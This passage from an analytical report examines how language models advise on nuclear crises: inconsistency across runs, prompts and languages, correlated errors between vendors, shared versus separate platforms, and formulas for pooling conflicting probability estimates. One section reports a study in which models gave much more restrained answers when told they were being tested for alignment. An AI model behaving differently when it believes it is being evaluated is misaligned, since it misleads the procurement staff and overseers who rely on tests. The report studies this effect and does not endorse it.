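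The researchers scored each pair with software that compares the meanings of texts, where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated. To calibrate the score, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content. All five models exceeded that level, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the differences in the OpenAI models, but not to below 0.25.

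The inconsistency score can exaggerate how much the advice conflicts. One published pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, as high as the average for the most inconsistent set. The first answer recommends talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommends a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences, and permission for sailors to use flares and other non-lethal means. A president could follow nearly all of both answers at once. A measure of textual similarity can't separate differences in wording from the more serious case where a model advises attacking in one run and holding back in the next.

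Multiple-choice tests can show how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios, then varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to eight newer models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation prompts, a model facing a crisis could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

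Five matching answers is a strict standard. A model that favours one of two options 80% of the time would meet it on only about a third of prompts (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 33%). The researchers also wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous and shuffled the options between runs, though their checks suggest that the order had little effect. All five runs matched 99% of the time on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, a question to which nearly every answer was no. Sampling matters most when the model has no strong preference. That is also when an officer is most likely to want advice, and a single query would not show how much the answers vary.

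A model that looks aggressive may also be inconsistent. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear choices came from prompts on which it also chose non-nuclear options. A staff that asked only once might mistake a nuclear choice for firm advice, when another run of the same prompt could have produced a non-nuclear one.

### Small changes to the question

Two officers rarely phrase a question in the same way, and the wording can change a model's answer. Shrivastava and colleagues rewrote their prompt 20 times without changing its meaning and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. For most of the models, the answers still differed in content about as much as answers to the original prompt did at a temperature of 0.2. Larger changes to the prompt produced larger differences, but they also altered the crisis, the countries or the adviser's role, so some of the advice may have changed for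 good reason.

The language of the question can matter much more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an invented nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model answered 30 times per condition. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to do all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With "Japanese" in place of "English" in that instruction, the rate was 37%.

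Translation errors can't explain the difference in that last comparison, because the rest of the prompt was the same. So an American and a Japanese staff could give the same model the same scenario and get opposite advice. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so language seems to change the decision only when a model is already close to the threshold for launching.

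The options a model is given can also change its answer. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that an older Gemini model tended to escalate when it had two choices but not when it had a third, intermediate one. If planners offer only "strike" and "do nothing", a model might recommend a strike when it would have recommended dispersing the aircraft had that been an option.

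### Different models in the same crisis

A model's repeated answers vary around an average, and that average differs between models. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, statistical tests distinguished 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. Touchent's board game produced a wider gap. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used a longer format, in which three models played national leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games and chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

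| Experiment | What it counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% (ERNIE) | 23% (GLM) |
| Touchent | Launches when already winning, in English | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-5.2 and three others) |
| Payne | Games in which the model reached tactical nuclear use | 64% (GPT-5.2) | 86% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

These figures do not give a stable ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 was the least likely of Payne's three models to reach tactical nuclear use, but it launched every time in Touchent's game, as did DeepSeek V3.2. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, all eight models, including these two, chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The rules explain much of this. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, guaranteed victory if they launched, and never mentioned casualties.

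Circumstances can matter more than the choice of model, even within one experiment. In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular storylines, so time pressure may not be the whole cause. Two of its escalations to all-out war also came from a rule that introduced accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. By contrast, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models chose "escalate" once in more than 700 decisions, in scenarios that also offered milder options.

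Models differ in how often they escalate, but a given change in the scenario tends to push them in the same direction. In the 320 games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding rival powers made war more frequent for all four models, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 30 for Claude Sonnet, although their starting rates differed widely. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, all of which escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Planners might therefore learn more by asking a model how its advice would change with the facts than by asking it whether to strike.

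People would show some of this variation too. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that American students had used in four crisis exercises. Agreement among the models was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the model, their choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. But the comparison does not show how often a second group of students would have matched the first, so it can't establish that models disagree more than people do.

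### Vendors and new versions

Vendors train their models on different data, shape the models' behaviour afterwards with different methods, and keep most of the details private. Jensen and colleagues could therefore measure the gaps between models but not explain them. Country of origin does not account for their results, because the model least likely to choose nuclear options (ERNIE) and the two most likely (GLM and DeepSeek) are all Chinese. Adl and Williams do report that Chinese and Western models differ systematically in how much weight they give to power. The two findings are compatible, since the groups can weigh power differently on average without one always being more aggressive, but a staff should not assume that it can predict a model's advice from the vendor's nationality. Two models that give different recommendations may still make related errors.

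Updating a model can make it disagree with its earlier version. Engineers call these changes in individual predictions churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn can disrupt systems built around the old version without improving accuracy. For example, when Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one in the medical-image experiments, average accuracy on X-rays barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but about 5% of the images moved into or out of the set on which all 50 models agreed.

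The Pentagon's plan to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release will make model changes frequent. Vendors can also change an online model without telling customers. If C's estimate falls from 55% to 40% overnight, the cause may be new reports about the brigade or a new version of the model. C can find out by running yesterday's file through today's model, if it kept the file and the earlier version's answers.

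### From simulated crises to real advice

Simulations are useful for showing that a model's answer depends on something that should not matter. If adding one sentence or running the model again reverses a recommendation while the facts stay the same, the recommendation is fragile, even if the crisis is artificial. The frequency of nuclear strikes in a simulation is much weaker evidence of the advice a commander would receive.

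One reason models disagree is that they behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, in all 32 combinations, and each model answered every prompt ten times. Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the prompts and repeated the experiment. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

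The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the chance of success lost influence; the weight of civilian harm did not clearly increase overall. A procurement office that tests for restraint might therefore approve a model that gives different advice in use. However, the cue was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show whether models react the same way to subtler signs of a test.

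The tested products also differ from the ones staffs use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested ordinary commercial models from companies with Pentagon contracts, and cautions that the results don't prove how private military versions behave. A military system may add classified documents, its own instructions and search tools, any of which could change the answers. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, which a version configured for military work might answer.

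Jensen and colleagues' main test limited models to fixed options, which leave out much of what an adviser does. A model could not, for example, request another satellite pass or suggest consulting an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts and reran them, models chose it in 19% of answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to one of the original options with conditions attached, so the fixed options probably distorted the results only moderately. The benchmark also has no correct answers and no human comparison, so it can show that GLM threatens nuclear force more often than ERNIE, but not which of them gives better advice.

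In most of these experiments, the models decide what a state should do, while the three agencies are trying to estimate what the brigade will do. Payne's games come closest to an intelligence assessment, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a ladder that goes up to 1,000. But the models faced different opponents with different histories, so these figures do not show how far apart their forecasts would be if all three had read the same file.

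## How alike different AI systems are, and whether agencies should share one

If all three agencies reported that the missile brigade would probably launch, the commander would be much more confident than after one such report. That extra confidence is justified only if the agencies' systems tend to be wrong on different occasions. Error correlation measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 when knowing one source's errors doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when the two always err together, so the second source adds no information.

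Models that often contradict each other can still have correlated errors, because they may differ on close calls and fail together on the hardest questions.

### Identical wrong answers

Good models agree whenever both are right, so their overall agreement rate does not measure how correlated their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm and 349 models answering 12,032 on Hugging Face. Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

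Two models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, made slightly more similar mistakes. Even after allowing for company and architecture, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, possibly because better models have stopped making careless mistakes and the questions they still miss are the ones that mislead everybody.

AI models' wrong answers match partly because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, a majority vote fails when most of the models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those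 the vote got wrong.

### Forecasts from different vendors

Intelligence assessments resemble forecasts more than exams. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with some background. Each model gave a probability for each question. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each probability and correlated the resulting errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, a mean of 0.77. Without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the mean was 0.78.

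This number overstates how many misconceptions the models share. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer roughly 50% to everything will both be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors correlate almost perfectly because the outcome is the same for both, even if they share no false beliefs. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

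Newer tests avoid leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had a correlation of 0.94. This correlation is between the models' forecasts, not their errors, and well-informed experts would also tend to favour the same teams. But averaging the seven forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score, a measure of squared error, by only 0.005. The models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.55.

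### The effective number of sources

A short calculation shows how much correlated sources add. Suppose $n$ sources estimate the same thing. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, which is the average squared error. Every pair of sources has error correlation $r$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

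Independent sources have $r=0$, so the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated group therefore does as well as a smaller number of independent sources, $n_{\text{eff}}$, for which $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the expression above:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Three systems with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1. The table also shows the result for eight systems, which is the number of vendors now authorised on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. It also gives the upper limit, $1/r$, however many systems are used.

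| Error correlation | Three systems | Eight systems | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Spiro puts the effective number for the three models at about 1.3, but under this formula that is the maximum, and the value for three models is lower.

The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but real systems meet neither condition exactly. If Agency B is much less accurate than Agency A, giving both equal weight can produce an average worse than A's estimate alone, yet the formula never gives a result below 1. If A and C are near copies of each other and B is different, a single average correlation doesn't show that B is the one worth keeping. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the sources share, such as the overestimation Spiro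 found.

Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful than asking several. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. At those rates, 30 answers from different models are worth 1.65 independent answers, and 30 from the same model are worth 1.1. Agency C would therefore learn very little by asking its model the same question again.

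### What agreement is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, much as an analyst decides whether a report supports a claim. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

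Some of those errors may come from ambiguous sentences, where the majority answer is only the more popular one. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent models. By a rougher estimate, ten people counted as between 4 and 6 independent people, so people were more independent than the models but still far from fully independent. Agreement among the models was still informative, because their majority answer was right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% when they were not. A commander should treat nine matching answers as good evidence, but much weaker than nine independent confirmations.

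A model's agreement with itself can be weak evidence that its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least four-fifths of the answers matched, and in 48% of those the most common answer was wrong. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 times out of 14, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 did so 6 times out of 12, too few to rule out chance.

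A model can also check another model's work, in which case the danger is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the probability of this into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

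The first part is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no question. The table applies it to two equally accurate models answering 1,000 questions.

| Wrong answers per model | Error correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 33 | 133 |
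| 100 | 0.36 | 42 | 115 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 20 | 61 |
| 100 | 1 (one shared model) | 100 | 0 |

Making the models more independent reduces shared errors, which go unnoticed, but creates more disagreements that somebody has to settle. In each disagreement, the two models are equally likely to be right. Of the changes in the table, only better accuracy reduces both shared errors and disagreements.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within one model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, measured with classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims on average. Mixing families reduced this only to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it slightly increased the rate. For an agency choosing a second model as a checker, the model's accuracy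 therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different developer.

They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Staff ask two models separately whether six vehicles are fuel trucks, and then whether they are not. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if both models do this, they share the same error. The check misses consistent errors, such as when both models wrongly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

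Correlations between pairs of systems also don't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, they all fail on question 1. If they instead miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, they never all fail together. In both cases, every pair has a correlation of zero. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as expected from their pairwise correlations. The count is small, but the effective-number formula could make a large panel look safer than it is.

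### Newer models and better sources of difference

Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that newer models should be more alike. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the newest panel in this research, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, a task close to staff work. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 under a provisional regrading that accepted correct answers in unexpected formats. An overly strict grader can create correlation by marking the same correct answer wrong for every model.

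Six models with those correlations would count as 1.9 or 2.9 independent models under the formula. Sánchez does not draw that conclusion, and both numbers are very uncertain because they are based on 41 questions. The newer models still tend to fail together, but the studies' tasks and measures differ too much to show whether the correlation is rising.

A model's vendor is an unreliable guide to how independent it is from other models. Kohli's most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. However, *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found a higher correlation within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34). Its panel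 of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single member.

Choosing models for their differences may help more than choosing them by brand. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 forecasting questions and searched for the best team of five forecasts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The best team also used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting. They picked and scored the teams on the same questions, so the advantage might shrink on new ones.

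Models working as agents can also make different kinds of errors. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) classed two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's errors on scientific tasks as misuse of tools, and more than 80% of GPT-5.4's as reasoning errors. These errors occurred while the models were working, so they do not show whether the two models' final answers would be wrong on the same tasks.

Giving AI systems different evidence is a more promising way to make them independent. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each model its own part of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same material. Agencies A, B and C already work this way. The correlations above mostly come from models answering the same questions from the same material, so they probably overstate the correlation between an image classifier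 and a signals model. Circular reporting or a thorough deception could raise that correlation.

### The case for a common platform

The American military is moving towards common systems. In 2024, a five-year contract provided for thousands of Maven users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

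The best argument for sharing is that staff can find contradictions only if somebody puts the records side by side. The War Data Platform, the Pentagon's rebranded Advana system, does this for financial records. Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that the department has failed eight times to get a clean audit. Jules Hurst, its chief financial officer, says it cannot modernise all its financial systems in two years. Instead, staff feed data from 70 critical systems into the platform, where software reconciles transactions and helps to identify faulty sources. A similar platform for targets could have brought together the two conflicting records of the Minab school.

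This works only if the platform keeps both records and shows where each came from. Hurst describes the aim as an authoritative data environment, which makes sense for a payment that has one correct amount. If a platform kept only one authoritative estimate for the missile brigade, it would hide the contradiction without resolving it.

A shared system can also be more accurate, because the department can concentrate its money, data and testing staff on it. The effective-number formula gives how accurate it must be to beat the average of several separate systems. If three separate systems have an error correlation of 0.77, their average has 85% of the error variance of one system alone, so a shared system beats that average if its error variance is more than about 15% lower than that of each separate system. With a correlation of 0.2, it would have to be more than 53% lower. The more alike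 the available systems are, the less a department loses by choosing one and improving it.

Sharing one system also saves time. Officers who move between commands don't have to learn a new one, and a correction made once reaches everyone. With no rival estimates to reconcile, a staff can act sooner, which helps if the estimate is right.

### The case for separate systems

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without an unusual shock and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. In their hiring example, firms choose in turn from the same applicants. If they all use one ranking, the second firm's choice adds no new information about who is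 good. With separate rankings, each firm adds a new judgment, which can make up for lower individual accuracy.

Using different language models may not restore much of that benefit. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so model errors don't explain the whole difference.

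The hiring theory applies only loosely to intelligence, because firms compete for different people while the three agencies are advising one commander about one brigade. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from its own market model that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts that several algorithms provide better information than a single shared one, as long as the shared one is only about as good as each of them. The same condition applies in the break-even calculation, where a shared system wins if it is sufficiently better than the separate ones.

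A stronger argument for separate systems in war is that simultaneous failures do more damage than scattered ones. If ten airfields share a warning system that misses one attack in 20, an attack on all ten has a 5% chance of going undetected everywhere. If each airfield instead has a fully independent system with the same miss rate, the average number that miss the attack is still 0.5, but all ten will almost never miss it together, and aircraft from a warned airfield can help defend the others. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases. An enemy also has a greater incentive to study a recognition model that every command uses, because a disguise that fools it works everywhere.

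Separate systems are expensive, however, because each one needs its own staff and testing, and disagreements take up time even when the first answer was right. Israel accepts some of this expense and delay by having several agencies assess the same threats. Whether separate systems are worthwhile depends on how much harm a shared error would do. A common system is probably enough for a supply forecast, but an independent check is much more valuable for a decision to strike first.

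Agencies in a department can share only part of their AI systems. They can use common software for viewing data while collecting and labeling their own evidence. They can also run several models on one platform, and the Pentagon has done something close to this by offering several vendors' models on Maven. This looks like a weak source of independent opinions, because most of these studies tested different models on the same records, and the models often failed together. A platform that preserved each agency's separate evidence and estimate would keep more of the useful disagreement.

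Agencies could measure the correlation between their own systems by storing each system's answers and comparing them with what happened. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. No agency has 200 missile launches to learn from, but it could use more common questions, such as whether a convoy moved overnight. The result would be only a rough guide to how correlated the systems would be on a launch, since systems that make independent errors about convoys might still fail together on a rare event.

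## Methods for combining conflicting assessments

The commander must act on three estimates of the chance that the brigade will launch within a day: 80%, 30% and 55%. Pooling combines several probabilities into one using a stated formula. Here, common formulas give answers from 55% to 97% because they rest on different assumptions about what the agencies know. Yes-or-no judgments and rankings of options need other methods, and a majority vote on them can produce contradictory conclusions or no winner.

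### Averaging the estimates

Linear pooling is an ordinary average. If agency $i$ reports probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

With equal weights, the pooled estimate is (80 + 30 + 55) / 3 = 55%.

Logarithmic pooling works on odds, the probability of a launch divided by the probability of no launch:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

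Agency A's odds are 80/20 = 4, B's are 30/70 = 0.43 and C's are 55/45 = 1.22. Their product is 2.10, and with equal weights the pooled odds are its cube root, 1.28. That is a probability of 1.28/2.28, or 56%.

The two results are close because none of the estimates is extreme. If B had reported 1%, linear pooling would give 45% and logarithmic pooling 27%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity to low probabilities as a strength of the logarithmic formula. The sensitivity is useful if B has watched the crews go home, but a broken model that outputs 1% would lower the result just as much. Under logarithmic pooling, an estimate of exactly 0% from B would reduce the pooled probability of a launch to zero, however high the estimates from A and C were.

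Each formula also has an inconsistency. Suppose a new photograph arrives that is three times as likely if a launch is coming as if it is not. If each agency updates its own estimate and the staff then averages them, linear pooling gives 76%. If the staff averages first and then updates, it gives 79%. Whoever controls when the photograph is released can therefore shift the answer. Logarithmic pooling gives 79% in either order, but its answer depends on how finely the staff divides the possibilities. Suppose the agencies split the launch into two possible targets:

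| | Launch at the airfield | Launch at the port | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Agency B | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Agency C | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The agencies' overall estimates haven't changed, yet pooling the three columns and then adding the two launch columns gives 53% instead of 56%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula avoids both problems unless it adopts one agency's numbers. It also reports several statisticians' reply that a pooled probability is nobody's actual belief and need not behave like one.

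### Combining the evidence behind the estimates

An average always falls within the range of the estimates. That makes sense if the agencies all read the same file and interpreted it differently. But if each holds separate evidence, their combined evidence may support an answer outside that range. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore recommend logarithmic pooling, a form of averaging, when information is shared and multiplication when it is private.

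Combining estimates by multiplication requires each agency's prior, the probability it assigned before seeing its own evidence. Dividing an agency's current odds by its prior odds shows how strongly the evidence moved its estimate. If the prior was 50%, the prior odds were 1, so the current odds equal the strength of the evidence. An agency that started at 20% had prior odds of 1/4, so it needed evidence four times as strong to reach the same estimate.

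| Agency | Current odds | Strength of evidence, prior 50% | Strength of evidence, prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| C | 1.22 | 1.22 | 4.89 |
| All three multiplied | | 2.10 | 134 |

The combined odds are the prior odds times the product in the last row. With a prior of 50% they are 1 × 2.10, or 68%. With a prior of 20% they are 0.25 × 134 = 33.5, or 97%. In general, for $n$ agencies with a common prior $p_0$,

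$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The result is surprising mainly because of B. B started at 20%, so its evidence raised its estimate of a launch, even though 30% seems to count against one. The evidence from all three agencies therefore favors a launch. If the agencies had instead started at 70%, B's and C's evidence would both count against a launch, and the combined probability would be 28%, lower than any single estimate.

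All three estimates fall below a first-strike threshold of 90%, but 97% is above it. Whether the evidence supports starting a war would depend on the probabilities the agencies started from and whether their evidence was really independent, and decision-makers can't learn either from a percentage alone.

If C's file only repeats something A has already counted, the staff should exclude C, which lowers the result from 97% to 87% with a prior of 20%. Partial overlap is harder to handle. Dietrich and List say that neither averaging nor simple multiplication is right when some agencies share information and others don't, or when private evidence is correlated. The staff would have to trace the evidence behind each assessment. They would also have to find the priors, which may be difficult with AI systems. A classifier's prior depends partly on how often launches appeared in its training data,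 which may differ greatly from how often brigades launch, and a language model may have no stated prior.

A more thorough approach, supra-Bayesian pooling, treats the three reports as data. The staff would ask how often a launch had followed when A reported 80%, B 30% and C 55%. The answer would account for each agency's bias and any overlap. But the method requires a model of how likely every combination of reports is, and Dietrich and List see no obvious source for one.

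### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence on pooling comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, such as changes of leader and clashes at sea. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which the writers' own team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The organisers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 97% scores 0.001 if the brigade launches and 0.94 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 55% scores 0.20 or 0.30. Lower scores are better, so a bold forecast does better than a cautious one only when the boldness is justified.

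The project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues credit training and teamwork with improvements of about 10% each. They attribute roughly 10% of their lead over other teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. The formula for combining forecasts contributed the most, improving on an unweighted average by 35%.

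That formula used extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) recounts an example from Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders. Ten advisers each tell the president that an operation has a 70% chance of success. If they all read the same file, 70% is a reasonable conclusion, but if each has different evidence, the president should be more confident than any of them. In the tournament, a good algorithm might lower a diverse group's forecast from 30% to 15% or 10%, which corresponds to powers of about 2 and 2.6.

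For the brigade, the logarithmic pool gives 56% with a power of 1 and 68% with a power of 3. The second figure is exactly the Bayesian answer for three separate bodies of evidence and a prior of 50%. The power is in effect a guess about how much of the evidence is separate. Consistent with this, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that averages from teams of "superforecasters" (the top 2%, whom the project grouped into elite teams) needed little or no extremizing. This is probably because team members already shared most of what they knew.

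*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, within its model, that when forecasters hold different information, moving their combined forecast slightly further from 50% (extremizing) is more likely to help than to hurt. For rare events, however, this can be the wrong direction. Suppose three agencies begin at 20% and separate evidence moves each to 30%. Extremizing would lower their common estimate, but Bayesian combination raises it to 56%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that researchers have chosen the best degree of extremizing after seeing the outcomes, so it may not suit new questions.

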